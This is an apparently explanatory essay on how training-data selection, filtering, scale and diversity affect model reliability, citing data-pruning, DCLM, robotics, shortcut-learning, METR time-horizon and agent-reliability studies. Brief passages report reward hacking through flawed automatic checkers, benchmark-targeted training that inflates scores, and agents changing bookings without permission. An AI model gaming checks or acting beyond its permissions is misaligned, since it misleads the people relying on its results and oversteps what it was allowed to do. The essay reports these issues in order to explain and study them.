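Dropping a carefully chosen fifth of ImageNet's pictures barely lowers the model's score, while dropping a random fifth lowers it by only about a point. Retraining the same model can shift the score by about half a point either way, so careful selection probably beats random selection here, though not by much. ImageNet's creators had already filtered it, so a raw collection may contain more that a developer can safely discard.

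Pruning the training data reduced the compute needed for training but did not make the model more reliable. On 17 tests with distorted or restyled pictures, the network trained on all the data averaged 58.2%. Networks trained without the easiest 30% and the easiest half averaged 57.8% and 56.0%, and the one trained without the hardest 30% averaged 54.0%.

The team did not measure shortcuts, but the definition of the margin suggests how pruning would affect them. In the Waterbirds training set, only 240 of the 4,795 pictures (5%) show a rare combination of bird and background. Those 240 would be hard for a trial model that relies on the background, and the rest would be easy. If the model ranked the pictures perfectly, keeping only the hardest fifth (959 pictures) would keep all 240 and raise their share to 25%. A developer with little data who followed the advice to keep the easy examples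 would throw out the pictures that contradict the shortcut.

A wrong label also flips the sign of the margin, so a clear image of a duck labeled "landbird" would rank among the hardest examples. A developer who keeps hard examples therefore needs to know that the labels are mostly right, and whether the dataset is large or small for the task.

Pruning also made the categories uneven, because in some of them nearly every picture counted as easy. Sorscher and colleagues therefore guaranteed each category at least half the pictures it would have had under even pruning. Accuracy still fell very slightly in the categories where the full model was already least accurate. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score can't deliver the promised faster scaling, because the method is generally unsuitable when the developer keeps 30% of the data or less.

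### Filtering web text

Raw web text contains far more junk than ImageNet, so filtering can help more. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a contest in which only the data can vary. They fixed the model design and training recipe at each of five scales, supplied 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran 416 baseline experiments.

The developers' best recipe extracts the text from each page, applies simple rules against spam, removes duplicates and then scores each remaining document with a small classifier. They trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half are random web pages, and the other half are examples of what the developers want: instructions with good answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The recipe keeps the top-scoring 10%. After all the steps, 3.8 trillion tokens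 remain, or 1.6% of the original pool.

The table compares models with 7 billion parameters trained on this dataset, DCLM-Baseline, with models of the same size trained on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered web collection. The core score is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects.

| Dataset | Training tokens | Core score | MMLU |
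|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

At 140 billion tokens, switching to the better dataset raised the core score by 5.4 points. Doubling the amount of FineWeb-Edu raised it by only 3.2 points and required twice the computation. But doing both gave the best result, which is a reason to doubt that well-chosen data can replace a large amount of it. In a longer run with added code and mathematics, a model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 63.7% on MMLU, close to the 66.2% of the small Llama 3 model, which was trained on 15 trillion. Later projects, including Nemotron-CC, WebOrganizer and OLMo 2, have built on the benchmark or its methods.

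The text most people would consider well written did not produce the best results. When the classifier learned to look for text like Wikipedia's, the core score was 35.7 instead of 41.0. Replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources improved models trained on three weaker web collections by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but lowered the score of the model trained on DCLM-Baseline by 1.2. Human ratings of document quality were also little help in choosing data. My best guess is that the better data was more relevant, but only in the sense of being relevant to the tests. These consist mostly of questions, so text that answers questions clearly is good practice for them.

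 Copied test questions don't explain the gain, because removing the overlaps that the team could detect did not lower the MMLU score.

To build such a filter, a developer has to know what the model is for and have examples of suitable text. The filter tends to remove text unlike those examples. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline alone were weaker at code and mathematics, and Li and colleagues list fairness, safety and languages other than English as areas that still need work. Filtering could leave a minority language or dialect badly underrepresented. In a hypothetical case, a dialect makes up 1% of the documents, and the filter passes 2% of those but 10% of documents overall. The dialect's share of the training text then falls to 0.2%. The model's average score might still rise, and none of the scores above are reported separately for the groups who would notice the loss.

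### When the larger, dirtier set wins

A filter that keeps 1.6% of its pool works well as long as the pool is very large. For a training run of 138 billion tokens, the contest supplies a pool of 7.85 trillion, so about 124 billion would remain after filtering, enough for nearly the whole run without repetition. With a smaller pool, the model has to train on the same clean examples repeatedly.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested the effect of filtering on CLIP models. It compared training on a full pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on the 10% whose captions best matched their images. When training covered 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered set gave an average accuracy 7.5 points higher across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, the full pool did better. By then the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, but each pair in the full pool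 only three or four times.

They describe this with a scaling law in which repetition weakens the data:

error = a × n^b + d

Here n is the number of examples seen, a and d are constants, and b is a negative number that is further from zero for more useful data. On the first pass through a dataset, b has its full value, and after that it halves every τ passes.

A simple calculation shows how a larger, unfiltered set can outperform a smaller, clean one. It compares 10 million clean examples (b = −0.18) with an unfiltered pool of 100 million (b = −0.14). The researchers fitted these values of b for the best tenth of their data and for the whole pool, respectively. The set sizes and the half-life τ of two passes are invented. For simplicity, n is in millions, a = 1 and d = 0.

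After one pass, the clean set gives an error of 10^−0.18 = 0.661. On the second pass, b shrinks to −0.18 × 0.71 = −0.127. Doubling the number of examples seen then multiplies the error by 2^−0.127 = 0.916, which gives 0.605. The unfiltered pool never repeats in this case, so its b stays at −0.14.

| Examples seen | Passes through clean set | Error, clean set | Error, unfiltered pool |
|---|---|---|---|
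| 10 million | 1 | 0.661 | 0.724 |
| 20 million | 2 | 0.605 | 0.657 |
| 60 million | 6 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 100 million | 10 | 0.559 | 0.525 |

The clean set is better up to 60 million examples, but further training on it after that adds almost nothing. In the real experiments, the fitted curves for ImageNet showed that keeping the top 10% was best for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for runs between 100 and 350 million, and the top 30% for longer ones.

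A developer therefore needs to know how long training will last before choosing how strictly to filter the data. The exact training lengths at which the best level of filtering changes won't carry over to other projects. CLIP training compares each image-text pair with many others, so a larger pool offers disproportionately more comparisons and might delay that change. The experiments also measured average accuracy, so they don't show whether the unfiltered pool helped with rare cases in particular.

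### Diversity against volume in robot training

Robot researchers can separate the effects of data diversity and volume unusually well, because they decide how many places to visit and how many times to repeat a task in each. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) did this for two tasks, pouring water from a bottle and putting a computer mouse on its mat. People demonstrated each task with a hand-held gripper in 32 places, about 120 times per place, using a different bottle or mouse in each place. The researchers then trained robots on data from different numbers of places and different shares of the demonstrations, and tested them in eight new places with new objects.

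The robots' score kept improving as they were trained in more places, but adding demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 400 total demonstrations with 8 places, 800 with 16, and 1,600 with 32, so about 50 per place was enough each time. In the tests that varied only the surroundings, robots trained in more places did better even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

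The team then tried this combination of 32 places and 50 demonstrations on two new tasks. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robots succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding towels and 90% of attempts at unplugging a charger, all in unfamiliar places. Success rates still varied from place to place, with a standard deviation of 14 to 17 points.

This is good evidence for diversity over volume, but the small, varied dataset worked because the robots' vision came from DINOv2, the image model trained on 142 million selected pictures. When the researchers trained a vision network of the same design from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

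A developer who collects data this way needs to know what kinds of place the robot will work in, but doesn't have to list every factor that might matter, such as lighting or table height, because real places vary in all of them at once. Progress also gets harder. The fitted curve for the mouse task predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, each with its own mouse.

### Examples in which the cue fails

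If a developer knows which shortcut a model uses, the obvious remedy is to add examples that contradict it. For a program that identifies waterbirds by the water around them, these would be photos of ponds without waterbirds and photos of waterbirds away from water. The pond photos are usually much easier to collect.

In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) compared the two kinds of added examples in an artificial task. A network read sequences of ten numbers and answered yes or no. The core feature was a pattern such as two identical numbers side by side, and the superficial cue was the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. Each of the 200,000 original examples contained both the pattern and a 2, or neither. The researchers then added up to 100,000 examples of each kind and trained 1,191 networks.

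A network can stop using a shortcut without learning the right rule. Adding sequences with a 2 but no pattern taught the networks not to rely on the 2, but overall it had no significant effect on whether they recognised the pattern when the 2 was missing.

Adding sequences with the pattern but no 2 worked better in the end, although small amounts could do harm. With up to about 2,000 of these examples, or 1% of the data, the networks improved on the new kind of sequence but stayed the same or got worse on sequences with neither feature. They seem to have replaced one superficial rule, answering "no" when the 2 was missing, with another, answering "yes" when it was missing. Accuracy rose on every kind of sequence only when more examples were added. A developer who tested only the new kind of sequence would have seen steady progress throughout.

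The difficulty of the core feature also mattered. Networks learned to detect the number 1 anywhere in the sequence even when only one example had a misleading 2 for every 10,000 that had both features. If the pattern was a pair of identical neighbours, equal numbers of misleading examples and examples with both features were often not enough. These were small networks on an invented task, so the 1% threshold can't be used as a guide in practice. But the results suggest that a developer needs to know the shortcut, be able to produce both kinds of example, and test on all four combinations of the two features.

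### Retraining only the last layer

A model that has already learned the core feature may need much less new data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* builds on its finding that networks relying on the background can still recognise birds. The last layer of such a network weights and combines the features that earlier layers have extracted. The researchers train the whole network as usual, discard the last layer, and fit a new one on a small dataset in which every group is equally common.

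The two-clue bird program shows why balancing the data can work. In a balanced set, the scenery matches the label half the time, so its log-odds fall from 2.2 to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The bill's log-odds stay at 1.4, so the program classifies every bird by its bill.

The researchers tried the method on Waterbirds, on hair colour in the CelebA portraits, and on two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words like "never" are the misleading cue. In CivilComments, the task is to judge whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of a religion or other identity can mislead the model.

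| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

A little well-chosen data produced these large gains, which suggest that the networks had learned the core features but underused them. The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works. A user whose conditions match the training data would be better off with the original model.

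Balancing the whole training set by discarding examples worked less well than the last-layer method. The smallest of the four Waterbirds groups has 56 pictures, so a balanced subset can hold only 224 of the 4,795. Networks trained on such subsets reached worst-group accuracies of 89.1% on Waterbirds, 85.6% on CelebA and 68.9% on MultiNLI. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the last-layer method also trained on extra held-out examples. But it fits the idea that a large, unbalanced dataset is useful for learning features, as long as the weight given to each feature is set some other way.

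Retraining a network's last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned well. This happened with images combining MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs when the digit predicted the label perfectly in training. Retraining also only partly reduced an ImageNet model's preference for texture over shape. After its last layer was retrained on pictures with altered textures, the model based 34.0% of its decisions on shape, up from 21.4%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained on those pictures from the start. Retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%.

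The developer must know which groups matter and label a small set of examples by group. A follow-up method by Qiu and colleagues avoids most of that labelling by giving more weight to held-out examples that the model gets wrong.

### Auditing a dataset before training

Most of these remedies assume someone has already identified the insignificant feature. *Data AUDIT* (2023) describes a way to search medical images for candidate features, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extends it to other kinds of data under the name G-AUDIT. The later paper warns that as medical datasets grow, biases are more likely to go unnoticed during collection, and models may then exploit them.

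The audit gives each recorded attribute, such as the hospital or the patient's sex, two scores. Utility measures how much information the attribute gives about the label. Detectability reflects whether a model could identify the attribute from the image or other input. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut, because a model can detect it and use it to predict the label.

Pneumonia appears in 5.07% of the pooled MIMIC and NIH X-rays, which corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.289 bits per patient. Knowing the hospital reduces that to an average of 0.277 bits, so the hospital's utility is 0.012 bits, about 4% of the total. Networks easily told the two collections apart, so the hospital's detectability is close to perfect. Despite the low utility, the odds of pneumonia differ more than fivefold between the hospitals. The scores are therefore better for deciding which attributes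 to investigate first than for declaring a dataset safe.

In tests with hundreds of trained models, *Data AUDIT* reliably found planted artefacts that were almost invisible, and it also reports success with the natural attributes of a popular collection of skin-lesion images. G-AUDIT presents its rankings as hypotheses, so a developer still has to alter a ranked feature or compare groups to find out whether a trained model uses it. The audit also needs labels and metadata. If nobody recorded which scanner took each image, the scanner won't appear in the ranking, however strongly it predicts the disease.

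## What do researchers expect from further data scaling?

Researchers broadly agree that strict filtering needs an enormous pool of text and that the supply of human-written text is finite. Few claim that current models learn as much from each example as a person does. Researchers disagree about whether computing power and machine-generated data can make up for the shortage, and whether either would make models reliable.

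### How much text is left?

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective" stock excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on the rest more than once. The researchers expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval).

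Their 2022 estimate was much lower, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which they expected to run out by 2024. They raised it fivefold after finding that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers. They raised it by another two to five times because models can train on the same text several times with little loss. Both changes came from findings about how existing text can be used, so a further advance of this kind could move the date again.

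Datasets are growing so fast that uncertainty about the size of the stock changes the estimate of when it will run out by only a few years. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by the research institute Epoch AI, commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that the datasets of leading language models grow 2.7-fold each year. The small Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, datasets would grow from that size to 100 trillion tokens in about two years, 300 trillion in three and 1,000 trillion in a little over four. New writing would hardly delay the point at which the stock runs out. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, told Semafor in April 2024 that the data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year and the data used for training by 200%.

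Developers could still enlarge their models after the training text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains level off.

### What machines can add to the supply

Epoch AI expects human-written text to become scarce before 2030 but doesn't expect data as a whole to run out. Images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, though nobody knows how much text a second of video can replace in training. Models can also write training data. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

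Much of this synthetic data comes from reinforcement learning. A developer gives the model problems with answers that a program can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Developers can generate a lot of data this way from a little human-written data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of human-written tokens and produced trillions of generated ones.

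The number of tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much a model could learn from them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between data quantity, quality and coverage. For the bird program, another thousand ducks on ponds would add quantity, correcting the labels would improve quality, and ducks in car parks would add coverage. Reinforcement learning can supply plenty of examples, including some that are better than human experts would write when a program can check the answers. Coverage is harder to improve because somebody has to notice which situations are missing. According to Forethought, what models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to transfer only to a limited extent to other tasks, so developers may need to build training problems for most parts of a job.

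Automatic checking can also go wrong, because if the checker accepts an answer for the wrong reason, training will reinforce whatever produced that answer, much as the bird program learned to use the scenery.

### The case for scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Epoch AI similarly holds that new algorithms and data matter mainly because they let developers make good use of more computing power. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also believes in scale and co-wrote the 2020 study that popularized scaling laws for language models.

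The best argument for this position is that the same general recipe, with more computing power, has kept producing better models for years. But Sutton's lesson is about computation, not collecting more text. Reinforcement learning fits the lesson rather well, since it turns computation into training data. Someone could accept the lesson entirely and still doubt that another trillion web pages would make a model reliable.

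Epoch AI lists poor reliability and robustness among the problems of current systems. It notes that these problems have lessened only incrementally with scaling, and it is unsure which of them will ease by 2030.

### Sutskever's case for new methods

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs SSI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that pretraining data is "very clearly finite" and that he doubts a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He said pretraining had been a safe investment because companies knew that more data and computing power would bring improvement, and they didn't have to think hard about which data to use.

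Sutskever's deeper worry is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A teenager has seen a tiny fraction of the amount of data a model is trained on and knows far less, yet understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. Sutskever described a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. He compared such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

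He suspects that developers make this worse when they choose problems for reinforcement learning. They want good results at a model's release, so they take inspiration from the public tests, and the scores then overstate how useful the model is. If he is right, more training data of this kind would raise test scores more than it would improve reliability elsewhere.

Forethought accepts that trained networks generalise badly but draws a more optimistic conclusion. A network trained on chess will play Go badly, yet the same learning algorithm can master both games. AI systems might therefore discover an algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. This is a reply to Sutskever's doubts about progress, but Forethought in effect concedes his main point, because the improvement would come from a new method.

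Accounts of recent progress also differ somewhat. Forethought thinks that limits on data have somewhat reduced the gains from pretraining, and that techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, gives other reasons for the pause in ever-larger pretraining runs: companies ran out of chips, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. By its estimate, a run with a hundred times the computation of GPT-4's would occupy 800,000 chips for months. Both explanations could be true, but a developer who believes chips were the main constraint has more reason to expect large gains once new data centres open.

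### Better data or a different design

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, argues that working systematically on data is more effective than collecting more of it. Better filtering alone raised the estimate of the text supply fivefold, which supports his view. Forethought adds that much of what researchers measure as progress in algorithms may come from better data.

The main reply is that further improvement from this source may get harder. So far, developers have mostly been raising the quality of their data towards the level of human experts, and they can't simply collect examples better than that. This limit seems a distant concern for reliability, though, because most of the failures in the X-ray and bird experiments involved ordinary cases that were rare in the training set. Developers can collect more of those, such as photographs of ducks in car parks, without superhuman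 expertise.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expect current architectures to stay unreliable whatever data they train on. One argument for this view is that errors accumulate over long tasks. If a model has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, independently of the others, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. More data may reduce the error rate, but at any fixed rate above zero, the chance of success still falls toward zero as tasks get longer.

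This assumes that the model never notices its mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the research organisation METR, attributes the growing length of tasks that models can complete mainly to their being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Training can also fix some failures that seem to come from a model's architecture. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned to spell out a word before counting its letters. Neither point shows that training will fix every such failure.

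Marcus and LeCun disagree with proponents of scaling about why models are unreliable, as well as about what more data will achieve. They attribute the unreliability to the models' design, which an experimenter could test by training different designs on the same growing dataset. Ng mostly objects to how developers spend their effort. Sutskever and Epoch AI agree that text is finite and that models lack human robustness, and differ mainly about how much more the existing training approach will improve models.

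### METR's two time horizons

METR gives models more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve to predict a model's chance of success from the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure task difficulty, not how long a model spends working.

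Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on the current set. The sets differ, so the sevenfold difference is only a rough guide to progress. METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, and it was still the newest model in METR's log that August.

The 50% horizons are much longer. METR gives Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, more than five times the 80% figure. It warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, because the latest models fail relatively few of them (METR, 2026).

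A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that it has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

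Real work is also less self-contained than METR's tasks and has less clear criteria for success. Models performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### What another nine costs

Even 80% is a low standard for unsupervised work. Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on computer vision, argues that each additional nine takes about as much effort as the one before.

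We can extrapolate from the horizons if we assume that a model's log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles. When task length drops from 16 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes, Mythos Preview's success rate rises from 50% to 80%, which raises the log-odds from 0 to 1.39. That drop is 2.37 halvings, so the log-odds rise by 0.585 per halving. The last three rows of the table assume the same rate continues.

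| Chance of success | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | about 70 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 16 seconds |

Each extra nine of reliability shortens the tasks a model can complete about sixteenfold, or four halvings. If horizons double every seven months, the average since 2019 in METR's paper, a model would need about 28 months to gain another nine on tasks of a given length. At the faster recent pace of tenfold a year, reported in the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, it would need about 14. Equal time per nine is close to what Karpathy describes, though developers have also been spending more each year. According to the forum post, the pace should slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing budgets.

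The bottom rows are guesses, since nobody has shown that the line continues that far. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It does expect horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, as the 50% and 80% horizons have.

### Giving an agent the same task five times

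METR measured whether models succeed more often. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released in the 24 months up to mid-2026. The models acted as agents, using tools and taking actions on their own. The team used two benchmarks, GAIA, which has 165 research tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

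Each agent attempted every task five times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that solves a task in five out of five attempts scores 1 for consistency, one that solves it four times scores 0.36, and one that solves it three times scores 0.04. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and another solves every task three times out of five. Both are 60% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.04. A user could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but would have to check everything the second one did.

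The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and changed the format of the data. To measure predictability, they asked each agent how confident it was and compared its stated confidence with its results. An overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability.

That score improved only a little over the 24 months, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Consistency remained low. Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA the agents got no better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they solved than to those they failed. Most models coped well when tools failed, but many did worse when somebody merely reworded the request. The newest models broke rules less often, for example by changing a booking without permission.

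Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their attempts vary more. The consistency formula may also contribute, because an agent that fails all five times scores 1, the same as one that succeeds all five times. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it three times out of five therefore gets a lower consistency score, even though it has become more useful.

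This helps reconcile the two sets of results. A model can succeed at longer and longer tasks while remaining erratic on those near the limit of its ability. Both sets are narrow, however. The agent study used two benchmarks with one set-up each, and other set-ups could give different results.

### Why these gains can't be credited to data

Mythos Preview's longer horizon shows that reliability, measured as success on tasks of a given length, can improve as systems advance. This is evidence against the view that current designs have stopped improving. But like other comparisons between generations of models, it can't show that extra training data caused the improvement, because the developers may also have changed the reasoning methods, tools or other factors.

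Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, which suggests that the training method is one cause of reliability. They also suspect that calibration and safety improved because developers deliberately trained for them. Neither they nor METR compared versions of one model that differ only in training data, and building such versions would be expensive at the scale of the leading models.

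The same gap in the evidence also weakens the sceptics' argument. Low consistency in the newest agents doesn't show that more data failed to help, because the agents might have been even less consistent without it.

### From average loss to a particular task

Forecasting what more data will do for a given task takes two steps. A scaling law such as Hoffmann's predicts the average loss from the amount of data, and a second formula converts that loss into a score on the task:

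score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

The constants a, b and c come from smaller models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues to check how often the second step works. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend.

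A model's score on a task can jump suddenly even when its underlying skills improve steadily. Suppose a task has 20 steps and counts as solved only if all of them are right. As accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the chance of solving the task goes from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. A forecaster who had seen only a model that solved 1% of tasks would have little reason to expect one that solved 82%. Scoring each step separately turns some of these jumps into smooth curves, but not all.

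The forecast also depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. When they used ordinary web text, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on C4. When they used computer code, the order reversed. Small differences in set-up also mattered. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell with scale in one project but followed a clear trend in another.

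Epoch AI says that performance tends to improve predictably once a task starts to show substantive progress. This removes part of the conflict by excluding tasks on which models haven't yet begun to improve, but it doesn't account for tasks on which scores fall or fluctuate. Epoch's forecasts also concern broad progress over several years, and averages are easier to predict than individual scores. If 46 scores each varied independently by 5 points from one model to the next, their average would vary by only about 0.7 points.

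The 39% figure isn't a general law either. Lourie and colleagues reused other teams' models and found that one test appeared to have no trend only because the models in one project were too similar. They think better measurement may make more tasks predictable.

### What a planned tenfold increase would justify predicting

Suppose a developer increases a fixed-size model's training text from 3 trillion to 30 trillion tokens. With the re-estimated constants for Hoffmann's formula, the part of the loss due to limited data falls from 0.057 to 0.025. The probability the model typically gives the correct next token rises by about 3% of its previous value. A forecaster may reasonably expect roughly that gain on text like the training text, and some improvement on broad averages of test scores.

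Even a tenfold increase in training data would take the formula well beyond the original experiments. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a fitted law remains accurate beyond the data used to fit it, and only 13 of the 51 papers they surveyed involved training models with more than 2 billion parameters. The increase would take about ten times as much computation, or a hundred times as much if the model grew in proportion. A second tenfold increase would need 300 trillion tokens, the entire estimated stock of human-written text.

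To predict how well a model will perform on a particular task, a forecaster needs results from smaller models on that task, in the developer's own set-up, that already show a steady trend. To predict results for the group on which the model performs worst, the forecaster also needs to know what the new data contains. For example, a hospital group that plans to go from 100,000 chest X-rays to a million could train trial models on 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 images, drawn in the proportions it expects to collect, and record how many sick patients each model misses at each hospital.
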